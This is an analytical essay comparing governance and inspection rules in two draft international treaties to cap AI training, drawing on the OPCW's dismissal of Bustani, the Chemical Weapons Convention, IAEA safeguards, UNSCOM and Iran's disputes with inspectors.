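Council members also have different motives from American legislators. They are diplomats whose careers depend on their governments, so a delegate whose government likes what the director-general is doing has no personal reason to defend the council's authority against her. American legislators often side with a president of their own party too, but the president can't take away their seats. A treaty can give the council the means to resist the director-general, but the motive has to come from national interests, which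 may favour collusion.

Members of a treaty can also leave, and the threat to leave restrains the bodies that govern it. This threat mainly helps powerful states, because an AI treaty would survive the departure of a state with no large data centres but probably not that of the United States or China.

Those same two states have the most to hide and the greatest ability to break a cap on AI training. A national constitution would not normally make the most likely defendants permanent judges, but an AI treaty can hardly avoid giving these two states a large role, because it would restrain very little without them.

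### Fifteen members and no veto

The draft treaty for an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) came out in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and is on the book's website as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It would ban large training runs and create the ISIA to enforce the ban. Its drafters say they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration, so negotiators would have to fill any gaps.

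Under *Article III* of the draft, a conference of all the parties, with one vote each, sets overall policy, adopts the budget and elects ten of the executive council's 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) hold the other seats. The council appoints and oversees the director-general and approves challenge inspections.

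The permanent members have no veto, so the elected members can outvote them. Appointing or recalling a director-general takes two-thirds of the council, which is ten votes if all 15 members count. The ten elected members could therefore dismiss a director-general whom all five permanent members wanted to keep. A challenge inspection needs a majority, so eight elected members could send inspectors into an American data centre even if every permanent member objected.

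Changes to the technical rules, including the cap on training, can pass with even fewer votes. If members don't reach a consensus after 24 hours of discussion, a majority of those "present and voting" decides. The quorum is ten, so six votes are enough when only ten members attend. Abstentions normally don't count as votes under such a rule, so if five of the ten abstained, three states could change the cap against the wishes of two.

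The permanent members could defend themselves if they acted together with one elected member. Six votes against would block any appointment or recall that needed ten. If the six stayed away, the nine remaining members would be one short of a quorum, so the council could not decide anything. Any six members could use the same tactic against a challenge inspection.

Neither the United States nor China seems likely to accept these odds. The conference elects the ten rotating members, and most states own few advanced chips, so many of those members would risk few secrets of their own by voting for intrusive inspections. But no single state could shield itself from inspection, which is an advantage in a treaty whose most powerful members are also the most likely to violate it.

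The permanent members would also have a less obvious influence over the director-general. She serves for four years and can be reappointed once, while elected members serve for two. Every elected seat will therefore have come up for election between her appointment and the vote on her second term. Only the five permanent members are certain to take part in that vote, so she has more reason to please them than their five votes out of 15 alone would give her.

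Montesquieu would have objected most to the council's role as judge. The council approves an inspection, hears the result, decides whether the state broke the treaty, and chooses the response. It can require the state to give up hardware, or recommend that other states take "protective actions", up to military strikes. No court reviews any of this, and no rule stops an accused state from voting on its own case.

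A court would also help settle contradictions in the text. Under Article IV, the council needs a two-thirds vote to exempt an activity such as medical research from the training cap, but Article III requires only a majority for all decisions except those to appoint or recall a director-general. Lawyers would probably apply the more specific rule. A state with eight votes for an exemption could still argue that the majority rule applies, and the council itself would presumably decide that question by majority vote.

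The director-general can also weaken one of the few internal checks. She may create and disband technical divisions, and one of the original divisions is Legal and Compliance, whose lawyers are most likely to tell her she has exceeded her powers.

### Two members with a veto each

The coalition draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), proposes a council that initially consists of the United States and China, with no conference of the parties. All "proactive" council decisions require consensus, and each council member can veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the staff under the director-general. The council approves challenge inspections, sets policy, adopts the budget, and appoints and can recall the director-general.

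| Decision | ISIA draft | Coalition draft |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a challenge inspection | Majority of the council (8 of 15) | Both council members |
| Appoint or recall the director-general | Two-thirds (10 of 15, if all members count) | Both council members |
| Keep an emergency change after 30 days | Majority of those present and voting | Both council members |
| Adopt the budget | Conference of all parties | Both council members |
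| Amend the main text | No party objects | Both council members |

The vetoes protect the two states from each other and from their common staff, so neither has to fear that a hostile majority will send inspectors into its laboratories. But they also let each state block any inspection of itself on suspicion and any finding that it violated the treaty. If an accused member had to stand aside, the council would need at least a third voting member to judge the case impartially, because with only two members the accused's chief rival would be the sole judge.

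Every other party is bound without a vote. The council may invite some of them to join its debates, and they can suggest amendments, but the council need not adopt them. The United States and China could together rewrite the entire agreement, including the rules on who sits on the council. The two countries also have direct authority over other countries' developers. Training runs above 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps that chips perform) need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both present at the site. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips could do that much computing in about a week. A university in Seoul with that many chips therefore could not start a ten-day run if either inspector refused.

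Scher and colleagues defend the small council on the grounds that it reflects where power over AI lies, and that an agreement is most flexible when few parties have to approve changes. Their argument has some merit. Suppose each member has a veto and independently accepts nine proposals in ten. A council of two would then adopt 81 per cent of proposals, a council of five 59 per cent, and a council of 15 only 21 per cent. The council can admit new members, but if each one also gets a veto, the council will become less able to act.

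Even with two members, deadlock can weaken the rules. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a cap left unchanged for three years would allow a level of capability that took 27 times as much computing when the cap was set. The draft's limits on research are meant to slow this progress, but to the extent they fail, a member that wants looser rules can get them by refusing to agree to tighter ones.

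The consensus rule may also make it impossible to remove a biased director-general before her term ends. Suppose she regularly treats discrepancies in Chinese declarations as clerical errors, and the United States wants to recall her but China doesn't. The draft does not define "proactive", but a recall is presumably a proactive decision and so needs consensus, which means she stays. The United States can veto her decisions one by one, but it can't use a veto to make her open an inquiry.

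Two other provisions reduce the damage. The technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both governments, and each government also runs its own verification. The United States would therefore see the Chinese discrepancies even if the director-general ignored them, and it could refuse her a second term. But if the two governments can't agree on a successor, the draft doesn't provide for an acting head, and a member that wants a weaker treaty may be content to leave the post vacant. The United States stopped the World Trade Organization's appeals body by blocking appointments until, in December 2019, too few members remained to hear new cases.

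### Thirty days of emergency power

Because computing limits can go out of date suddenly, both drafts let the director-general act on her own authority to change the FLOP thresholds for training, the size of chip cluster that owners must place under monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. A change takes effect immediately if "inaction poses a security risk", and lasts 30 days unless the council extends it. The two drafts use almost identical wording, which leaves important questions open.

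Neither text restricts her to tightening the limits. The condition about security suggests that the drafters had tightening in mind, but she decides whether that condition is met. She could loosen the limits on the grounds that a state outside the treaty is building something dangerous and a member must be free to train a defensive system at once.

Loosening the limits for 30 days could do permanent harm. Both drafts ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second and might sustain half of that in practice. At that rate, a data centre with 50,000 of them would complete about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days, or 64 times the cap. The resulting model would still exist after the emergency change lapsed. Tightening the limits by mistake is expensive but mostly reversible. Idling the whole data centre for 30 days would cost its owner $72 million, at two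 dollars per chip per hour. A treaty should therefore let the director-general lower the limits in an emergency but not raise them.

Neither draft prohibits renewing an emergency change. If a director-general reissued the same change on day 31, members could fairly object that she was evading the requirement for council approval. But she could instead lower the threshold by a slightly different amount and call it a new change. Twelve such changes would cover all but a few days of a year. The drafters could prevent this by requiring the council's consent for any further emergency change on the same subject within a year.

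It is also unclear whether the council can end a change early. Under the ISIA draft, the council oversees the staff and takes most decisions by majority, so it could presumably reverse the director-general within days. But the draft also says, without qualification, that such changes "remain in effect for thirty days". The coalition draft has the same sentence, and mentions the members' vetoes only in connection with approval after the 30 days, but elsewhere it gives each member a general veto over the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues comment that rapid decisions by that body "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member", which suggests that a veto takes effect immediately.

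If a veto takes effect immediately, the emergency power is weakest where it might be most needed. Suppose the director-general learns that a Chinese developer has found a training method that makes runs well below the cap dangerous. She lowers the cap, China vetoes the change within the hour, and the run continues. If the veto has to wait, companies in both countries may stand idle for a month because of one official's mistake. Making the veto wait still seems better, provided that she can only tighten the limits and can't keep renewing the order, because those conditions limit the possible losses.

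States have 120 days after the treaty enters into force to move large clusters into monitored sites. But if the director-general halves the size at which a cluster must be monitored, the rule immediately covers many more owners, and neither draft gives them any time to comply. She doesn't have to publish her reasons or consult anyone first. These powers make the rules on who can dismiss her, and on what grounds, particularly important.

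### How the OPCW's members dismissed their director

The best-documented test of that question is the dismissal of José Bustani, the Brazilian diplomat who was the OPCW's first director-general. The member states appointed him in May 1997 for four years. In May 2000, a year early, they renewed his term by acclamation until May 2005.

Some of the largest contributors were soon unhappy. On 23 February 2001 the British ambassador and others told Bustani they were concerned about his major cuts to inspections, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2002), the record of the British Parliament. In a similar call that April, a British representative pressed for assurances that he had corrected evident shortcomings in financial controls.

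On 28 February 2002 the United States' representative asked Bustani to resign. The Sun Journal later published an account of a meeting at which John Bolton, a senior State Department official, demanded that he leave. By this account, when Bustani refused, Bolton said the Americans would get rid of him another way, and left. In March the State Department circulated a list of 30 complaints, and the United States asked the OPCW's executive council to call on Bustani to resign.

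The motion failed because only 17 council members supported it, and decisions of substance needed two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes. Five members opposed it and 18 abstained. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, mistakenly reported at the time that the motion had passed. After the vote, the United States called a special session of the conference of all member states, where the rule was two-thirds of those present and voting.

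Before the vote, American officials suggested that the United States would withhold its dues, 22 per cent of the budget, if Bustani stayed. He put the US contribution for 2002 at 12 million euros, half of it still unpaid. In his *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), he asked the delegates whether six million euros was too high a price for the organisation's independence. He also said that his accusers had rejected his offer of an independent inquiry, and that one member state had tried early in his tenure to make him hand over copies of all inspection reports. Bustani was defending his job, so his account is one-sided, but the attempt he described resembles the private access that Stone documented at the IMF.

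The American delegation denied that it was bullying the organisation and, in a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute (2002), accused the director-general of an "abdication of transparency, of responsibility, and of judgement". The conference held a roll-call vote on 22 April, after the 24 hours that the rules set aside for seeking consensus (OPCW 2002). Forty-eight states voted to dismiss him, seven voted against, including Brazil, China and Russia, and 43 abstained. The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) lists 113 participating states, but two were absent from the vote and others had lost their votes because of unpaid dues.

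The method of counting decided the result in both bodies:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Share of those voting yes or no | Share of all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council, March 2002 | 17 | 5 | 18 | 77% | 41% of 41 |
| Conference, April 2002 | 48 | 7 | 43 | 87% | 33% of 145 |

The motion against Bustani would have passed in the council if only yes and no votes had counted. If the conference had required two-thirds of all members, removing him would have taken 97 votes, and only 48 states voted for it. The ISIA draft requires a "two-thirds majority" for recall but doesn't specify which count applies. If it means two-thirds of those voting, and ten members attend and four abstain, four states could dismiss the director-general with two opposed.

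People still disagree about the American motive. Saxena, introducing an interview with Bustani in The Hindu, called it an open secret that the Bush administration saw him as an obstacle to its plans to attack Iraq. Bustani told the conference that critics blamed him for trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have opened the country to OPCW inspectors. But the British complaints of February 2001 came two years before the invasion and concerned budgets and inspections, so at least some of the dissatisfaction had other causes. An inquiry might have tested the charges against him, but none took place.

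### What the tribunal decided

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that he was not a staff member under its rules and that his dismissal was a political decision. The tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232* of July 2003. It held that a director-general is an international civil servant, and that a decision to end his appointment early is administrative even if the reasons for it are political.

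The judges accepted that the states had convened the special session properly, but found the stated reason for dismissing Bustani, a "lack of confidence" in him, extremely vague. If the body that appoints a director could dismiss him at will, officials would be exposed to pressure and political change. The judges did not rule out dismissal for grave misconduct, provided that the accused could first defend himself effectively before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had no such hearing, so they set the decision aside.

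The judgment establishes that the states dismissed him unlawfully, but it does not settle whether he had managed the organisation badly.

The judgment also came too late to protect the OPCW's independence. The conference had appointed Bustani's successor, Rogelio Pfirter, in July 2002, and Bustani did not ask for his job back. He received the pay he would have earned until May 2005, minus what the OPCW had paid him when he left, plus 50,000 euros in moral damages and 5,000 euros in costs. The OPCW paid him, although it was the United States that had demanded his removal. If the United States contributed its usual 22 per cent, its share of the moral damages was 11,000 euros, which is too little to deter a government from doing the same again.

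Legal scholars have drawn different lessons from the Bustani judgment. *The Relevance of Bustani Judgment of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO* treats the case as strengthening the autonomy of international organisations. A *Casenote* on the judgment points out that a chief administrator is more than just an employee. This dual position creates a difficulty, because an ordinary employee can reasonably expect to keep her job unless she misbehaves, but states have good reason to want more control over an official who can halt training runs in every member country.

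### Protecting a director without making her unaccountable

Making a director-general harder to remove leaves her freer to offend member states, but it also keeps a bad one in office longer. Fixed terms, assessed budgets and rules on dismissal can ease this conflict in different ways, and Bustani's case gives some indication of how well each works.

A fixed term is supposed to let the director-general act without fear until a known date, when the states can replace her. Both drafts copy the OPCW's formula of four years, renewable once. Bustani was in his second and last term and had no reappointment to lose, but the states ended the term early. The states had also made poor use of the renewal as a check. The OPCW later told the tribunal that some members had doubts about him in 2000 and agreed to renew his appointment only because there was no other candidate. But they had decided a year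 before they needed to, and could have spent that year reviewing his record or looking for a replacement.

Giving the director a single, longer term would remove the temptation to please the council before a renewal. The European Central Bank's president, for example, serves one term of eight years. But eight years is a long time to keep a director whose technical judgement has gone out of date, so five or six might be a better compromise for an AI treaty.

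Assessed budgets, in which each member owes a share fixed by a formula, are meant to prevent rich members from buying influence with voluntary contributions. The ISIA draft uses a scale derived from the UN's, with a floor and ceiling set by the council, and limits voluntary contributions to research on AI safety and help for member states. In the coalition draft, only council members pay, on a scale they agree among themselves. The OPCW's dues were also assessed, but the United States could still threaten not to pay them. Members can also underfund an organisation without breaking any rule. Bustani told the conference that the OPCW needed over 20 per cent more money for 2003 to keep up with its inspections, and that the main contributors would agree to no more than 10 per cent.

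A reserve fund would weaken the threat to withhold dues. A reserve equal to one year's budget would cover the missing dues of a member that pays 22 per cent for about four and a half years, which is longer than a director-general's term. If the United States and China each paid half of the coalition draft's budget and one of them stopped, the same reserve would last two years. This is a reason to spread dues among more states, but that would be difficult to combine with the coalition draft's voting rules, since other states are unlikely to pay for a body in which they have no vote.

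Rules on dismissal probably matter more than a fixed term or an assessed budget, because Bustani had both at the OPCW but no protection against a vague charge. Neither draft requires reasons for a recall or gives the director-general a hearing. A director-general under either draft would arguably be less secure than Bustani was, because both drafts expressly allow dismissal, while the Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't mention it. A recall for "lack of confidence", like the one at the OPCW, might therefore be lawful under either draft.

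If misconduct were the only ground for removal, however, states could not remove an honest director-general who was bad at the job. A treaty could set a separate procedure for each case. For misconduct, an independent panel would hear the evidence before the council voted. For poor performance, the council would have to publish its reasons, let her reply, and win the votes of two-thirds of all its members. The removal would then take effect only after several months, and this delay would make it much less useful to a government that wanted to stop a particular investigation.

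A delay in deciding whether to dismiss the director would be dangerous if she kept her emergency powers in the meantime. The council could suspend those powers as soon as it opened proceedings and pass them to a deputy, while she continued to direct inspections. States would then have less reason to seek her dismissal over an emergency order they objected to, and they could not remove her by declaring an emergency.

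## Limits on what inspectors may enter, see and report

A company facing inspection gets little protection from rules that shield a director-general from member states. It needs rules on who may request the visit, who may stop it, who comes, where they may go and what they may take away. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that the OPCW administers, covers all of this in detail. Suppose an AI treaty copied those rules word for word, and a rival state again suspected the data centre with 50,000 chips of running a forbidden training job.

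### Asking for an inspection and stopping one

A rival state files its inspection request with the executive council and the director-general at the same time. Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the request must stay within the treaty's scope and include all appropriate information behind the suspicion. Measurements of the suspected building's electricity use would probably be enough. The director-general checks that the request is complete, but the article gives her no power to refuse it for weak evidence.

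The council can block an inspection if, within 12 hours of receiving the request, it decides that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. This requires the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 on a council of 41, and neither the requesting state nor the state under suspicion may take part. If both states sit on the council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them oppose the motion, abstain or are absent.

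The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, instead requires at least 30 of the 51 members of its council to approve an inspection within 96 hours. An abstention therefore helps the inspected state, whereas under the chemical convention it helps the state that requested the inspection. If 40 per cent of each council's members supported an inspection, 40 per cent opposed it and the rest abstained, the chemical inspection would go ahead because only about 16 of 41 members would vote to stop it. The test-ban inspection would not go ahead, because it would receive only about 20 of the 30 votes it needed. If every member decided by tossing a coin, an inspection would go ahead more than 99.9 per cent of the time under the chemical rule and about 13 per cent of the time under the test-ban rule.

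Once a test-ban inspection has begun, the inspectors submit a progress report within 25 days. The inspection then continues unless a majority of the whole council votes to end it.

The test-ban treaty's stricter vote to start an inspection makes some sense for nuclear tests, because the council would seldom have to rely on one state's word. FAS's *Article IV*, an analysis of the treaty's verification rules, describes the monitoring system as meant to detect nuclear explosions anywhere in the world. A large data centre can also be detected by its heat and power use, but these don't reveal what the chips are computing. The chemical rule seems better for a suspected training run that could produce a system nobody can control, since delay could be disastrous. The test-ban rule would be adequate for a suspected late declaration.

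After a chemical weapons inspection, the council also reviews whether the requesting state abused its right to request one and, if so, whether that state should bear some of the cost. The test-ban treaty allows harsher penalties, including suspending the state's right to request inspections and its right to sit on that treaty's council.

### Who comes to the site

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a part of its annex on verification, bars nationals of the requesting state and the inspected state from the inspection team. The inspected state will also have had a chance to reject individual inspectors beforehand. According to the treaty text published by the OPCW, the organization's staff send every member state the names, nationalities and qualifications of proposed inspectors, and a state has 30 days to reject any of them, with or without a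 reason. Anyone it has not rejected by then counts as accepted.

A state can still object later to someone it has accepted, for example because it suspects them of spying, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the state has received notice of an inspection, it may not seek to remove anyone from that team. If it rejects so many people that the work suffers, the director-general refers the matter to the council.

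The requesting state can send an observer to the site if the inspected state agrees. The observer may communicate with his embassy throughout the inspection, and the inspectors must keep him informed of their findings. If the inspected state refuses the observer, the final report must record the refusal, which may look like an admission of guilt. A trained observer could learn a good deal from the cabling of a data centre, so an AI treaty should probably accept observers only from third states, or allow none.

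### Five days before the door opens

The company's government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. The inspectors must be at the edge of the site within 36 hours of arrival, and if the two sides still disagree about its boundary, they can negotiate for another 72 hours. Access must begin within 108 hours of arrival. Including the notice, the company might have five days before anyone enters. Inspectors should be inside most plants the state has already declared within about 27 hours of arrival.

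While they wait, inspectors watch the exits. They may photograph departing vehicles and search them subject to limits, but they may not search people or their personal cars. These measures suit a plant that might be hiding tanks of nerve agent, and they would also suit a search for hidden chips. A server with eight chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so 50,000 chips would weigh more than 800 tonnes with their servers, and the owner could hardly move them unnoticed. But watching the exits would not stop someone from sending a two-terabyte model over a ten-gigabit connection, which would take less than half an hour, or an engineer from deleting the job logs, which would take even less time.

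An AI treaty would therefore need a further rule requiring owners to preserve logs and stored models as soon as they receive notice of an inspection. It would be better still if they kept sealed copies at all times. If the records are safe, inspectors lose little by waiting another day, which gives an honest company time to cover what does not concern them.

Managed access rules let an inspected party protect unrelated secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. A chemical plant may remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment, log off its computers, and limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it withheld is unrelated to the suspected violation.

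Some of these measures would defeat an AI inspection. Chemical inspectors can do without access to most of a plant's computers because their evidence is in the pipes and tanks, but AI inspectors would need to examine a data centre's computers. The limit on sample analysis would adapt better to AI, as a test that reveals only whether a computing job broke the cap.

Random selection would also work well. Instead of showing inspectors everything, a site may let them choose a certain number of buildings at random to enter. Suppose a data centre has 100 halls and the inspectors choose ten. If a forbidden run occupies half the halls, the chance that they enter at least one of those is above 99.9 per cent. If it occupies only five, the chance is about 42 per cent. So random selection can keep inspectors out of 90 halls and still catch a very large run, provided they recognise the run when they see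 part of it.

The inspection may last no more than 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to an extension. National law can limit the inspection further. The convention takes account of a state's constitutional rules on searches and property. The regulations on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site apply different terms depending on whether the owner of the inspected site consents, and American law requires a search warrant if the owner refuses. A 1998 statute also lets the president refuse an inspection he thinks may threaten national security, although the convention gives members no such right. Congress could easily add a similar exception to an AI treaty, and other parliaments might follow.

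### What the inspectors may take away

The OPCW's inspectors may record only facts related to the suspected violation, and must not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. They send the director-general a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office. The inspected state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can mark information it wants kept inside the OPCW. The staff must adopt the state's changes "wherever possible", but the final decision is theirs. The final report goes to all members, while the detailed evidence stays in an appendix held securely at the OPCW.

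This arrangement tries to give everyone the conclusion they need without releasing the evidence for it, which could damage the inspected state. Members cannot check the conclusion without the evidence in the appendix, so the arrangement works only if they trust the staff.

The convention's Confidentiality Annex governs how staff handle the secrets they learn. Each employee's access depends on their need to know. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about it. Some sensitive plans and photographs may stay locked at the inspected plant so that they never enter the agency's files. Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the following five years, but their general duty not to disclose secrets has no end date.

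If any state alleges a breach, the director-general must investigate promptly and can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. But under the annex, the OPCW itself is not liable for a breach by its staff. A company whose methods leaked could bear the whole loss even if the inspector was punished. An inspector who has left for another country may be hard to punish.

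### A procedure that no state has used

No state had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The safeguards described above have therefore never been tested in practice. Nobody knows whether a council could assemble 31 votes in 12 hours, or how a government would behave during five days of arguing over access to a site.

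The lack of challenge inspections does not show that there was nothing to inspect. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argued that the American-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018 instead of launching air strikes after the chemical attack in Douma. In May 2026 the OPCW reported that a team supported by the Syrian authorities had found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions (AFP, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). A challenge inspection might also have missed them, but for years no state requested one.

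The staff cannot make up for this reluctance. The director-general reminded the council in October 2025 that his secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation" (OPCW, 2025). An accusing state may have to reveal how it learned of a site, and it will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, so it may prefer a milder procedure. On 5 March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom asked Russia for a clarification through the council, and Russia replied eight days later. France sent a further letter on 4 May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). Such a request puts a question on record and obliges the other state to answer within ten days, but it doesn't give inspectors access to a site.

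States can also let practical preparations lapse when nobody uses a right to inspect. By the end of May 2025, 51 states had not named the points of entry that inspectors would use, and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by requiring practice inspections every year at sites the inspectorate chooses by lot.

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari proposed that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to accuse another. They argued that challenge inspections tend to go unused when the violator has a powerful patron. An automatic trigger would solve that problem but create more work for honest companies. Suppose the treaty covers 1,000 data centres, one of them is violating it, and the trigger wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others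 each year. Even if the trigger always detects the violation, about ten of every 11 inspections will be at compliant sites. That may be tolerable if inspectors first respond to an alarm by requesting sealed records rather than visiting.

### The nuclear inspectors' model agreement

The IAEA's inspectors visit sites constantly, so their rules have had a much harder test. Most of its inspections take place under agreements that follow a 1972 model, INFCIRC/153. These require the agency to avoid undue interference in a state's peaceful nuclear activities and ask for only the minimum information it needs. Routine inspections normally concentrate on agreed "strategic points", places in a plant where inspectors can measure the flow of nuclear material without seeing everything else. If the state considers a design especially sensitive, the agency can examine the drawings on the state's premises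 instead of taking copies.

The model agreement also requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may give specific information to its board and to staff who need it for their work, but only to the extent necessary.

States have more power over the choice of inspectors under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards agreements than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state may object when the agency proposes an inspector or at any time afterwards, and the agency must then offer someone else. Later objections take effect without the chemical convention's 30-day delay. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director-general can refer them to the board for "appropriate action". But the agreements set no maximum number of refusals, so a state can remove the inspectors who know its programme best and remain within its formal rights, as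 Iran did in 2023.

### How American intelligence used the inspections in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes from 1991 to 1998. It borrowed most of its experts from governments, which kept paying them, and depended on governments for aerial pictures, listening equipment and tips. It could hardly have worked without this help, because Iraq hid weapons and moved documents before the inspectors arrived.

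In January 1999 The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. UNSCOM had started some of the eavesdropping itself. From 1996 its inspectors used radio scanners to listen to the units that were hiding weapons and guarding Saddam. A day after the first reports, The New York Times quoted American officials who said that US spies had worked undercover on inspection teams. In March The Washington Post reported that the United States had also hidden equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to listen to the Iraqi military.

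The officials who admitted the spying spoke anonymously. In public, the US government said it had helped UNSCOM carry out its mandate, and UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, denied that the commission had spied for any country. His predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, told Swedish radio in 2002 that the United States had tried to use the inspections to find out where Saddam was.

A duty to pass on only relevant information would not have prevented the first kind of eavesdropping. A recording that shows where guards are taking documents is relevant to disarmament, but it may also reveal where the president sleeps. Similarly, AI inspectors might need a list of every job on a cluster to find a forbidden run, and that list would also reveal a company's customers and military contracts. The rules therefore have to limit what inspectors record, who receives it and how long anyone keeps it. The second kind was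 possible because UNSCOM depended on a member's technicians, and only independent checks of the equipment could have exposed it.

The UN Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The UN hired and paid UNMOVIC's inspectors, who came from a wide range of countries. They were international civil servants, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence services but insisted that they receive no information in return. He reported to the Security Council every three months through the UN secretary-general, after consulting a group of outside commissioners.

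UNMOVIC worked in Iraq for less than four months before the March 2003 invasion, so the reforms had only a short test. No comparable spying scandal followed, and Blix declined to endorse American claims about Iraqi stockpiles that his inspectors had not found. This is some evidence that staffing and reporting rules matter.

An AI inspectorate would struggle to copy UNMOVIC's staffing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers on the most advanced AI systems at $500,000 to $3 million. If the inspectorate pays at the usual rate for inspectors, it may have to borrow engineers from governments or companies, as UNSCOM borrowed weapons experts. Paying engineers several times the director-general's salary would be awkward to defend in its budget, but would probably do less harm than the loss of independence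 that comes with borrowed staff.

### Iran's complaints against the IAEA

Iran has long accused the IAEA of leaks and bias. In June 2010 it barred two inspectors, alleging that they had given false information about its nuclear work and disclosed it prematurely. The agency replied that its report was accurate and that it had full confidence in the inspectors' professionalism and impartiality. In October 2019 Iran stopped an inspector at the Natanz enrichment plant, saying that a detector had found traces of explosive material on her, and withdrew her accreditation. The agency rejected Iran's account and said that preventing an inspector from leaving the country was unacceptable.

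In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors after Western governments criticised the country at the agency's board. The director-general, Rafael Grossi, said this removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to Iran. He conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted the withdrawal, but called it disproportionate and said it seriously affected the agency's work.

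Iran has also complained that reports to the board contain too much detail and regularly reach the press. Journalists do often obtain these confidential reports within hours, but the reports go to many governments, so the agency's staff are not necessarily the source. Iranian officials have also alleged that inspectors helped to identify scientists whom Israel later killed, though no public evidence has established this. In May 2025 the agency, in turn, reported conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. An inspected state that reads the inspectors' files may learn which questions to expect, and confidentiality rules that bind only the staff cannot prevent this.

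The accusation of bias rests largely on where the agency gets its leads. In 2018 Israel stole an archive of Iranian nuclear documents and shared material from it, and the agency later pressed Iran about places it had never declared. Iran said the agency was relying on fabricated Israeli documents. The agency replied that it checks the information it receives. Its own samples contained uranium particles that Iran had not credibly explained.

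The samples are good evidence against the charge of fabrication because they didn't depend on Israel's honesty, but they don't fully rebut the charge of selectivity. If a state's enemies supply most of the leads, inspectors can report truthfully on every site they visit and still examine that state more closely than others.

The dispute became much worse in 2025. On 12 June the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Iran accused Grossi of preparing the way for the war. He replied that military action was a political decision unrelated to the agency's reports. Iran suspended cooperation by law in July, agreed with the agency in September on terms for resuming inspections, and declared that agreement void in November after another critical resolution. By then inspectors had still not returned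 to the bombed enrichment sites.

An AI inspectorate could face the same accusation even if its staff behaved perfectly, since it can't control what governments do with a true report. It could make the accusation less plausible by publishing how many of its leads came from each group of states and by refusing to base a finding on a member state's intelligence alone.

### Testing the ISIA draft's inspection rules

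*Article X* of the ISIA draft would partly avoid the chemical convention's paralysis. A party may request a challenge inspection, and the council can also propose one based on analysis by the agency's own staff. But the article names states' independent information gathering as a key source for the agency, so the problem of selective leads would remain.

The host state must grant access within 24 hours of the agency's request. A cheat has less time than under the chemical weapons rules, but still more than enough to delete a model. For an honest company, 24 hours is short, especially because the article has no managed-access rules on what the company may cover. During the wait, officials from the agency or any member state may search people and vehicles leaving the site. The article does not exclude officials of the rival state, so they might search the bags and laptops of a company's engineers.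 A safer rule would allow only the agency's staff to search, limit searches to chips and storage devices, and require staff to seal a suspicious device without reading it.

The rule on choosing inspectors is easier to abuse. Both the inspected party and the party that called for the inspection must approve the team. If the inspected party refuses everyone, the article provides no way to proceed. The agency must work with states to maintain lists of approved inspectors, but there is no minimum length for a list and no procedure for when two lists have no names in common. Suppose the agency employs 200 inspectors, and the United States and China each approve 80. If each country rejects anyone the other seems to favor, there may be no inspector both accept.

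The requesting party can also misuse its power to approve inspectors. It might approve only those who are privately loyal to it, or reject a team and then blame the other side for obstruction. It is unclear whose approval would be needed if the council acted on its own staff's analysis rather than on a state's request.

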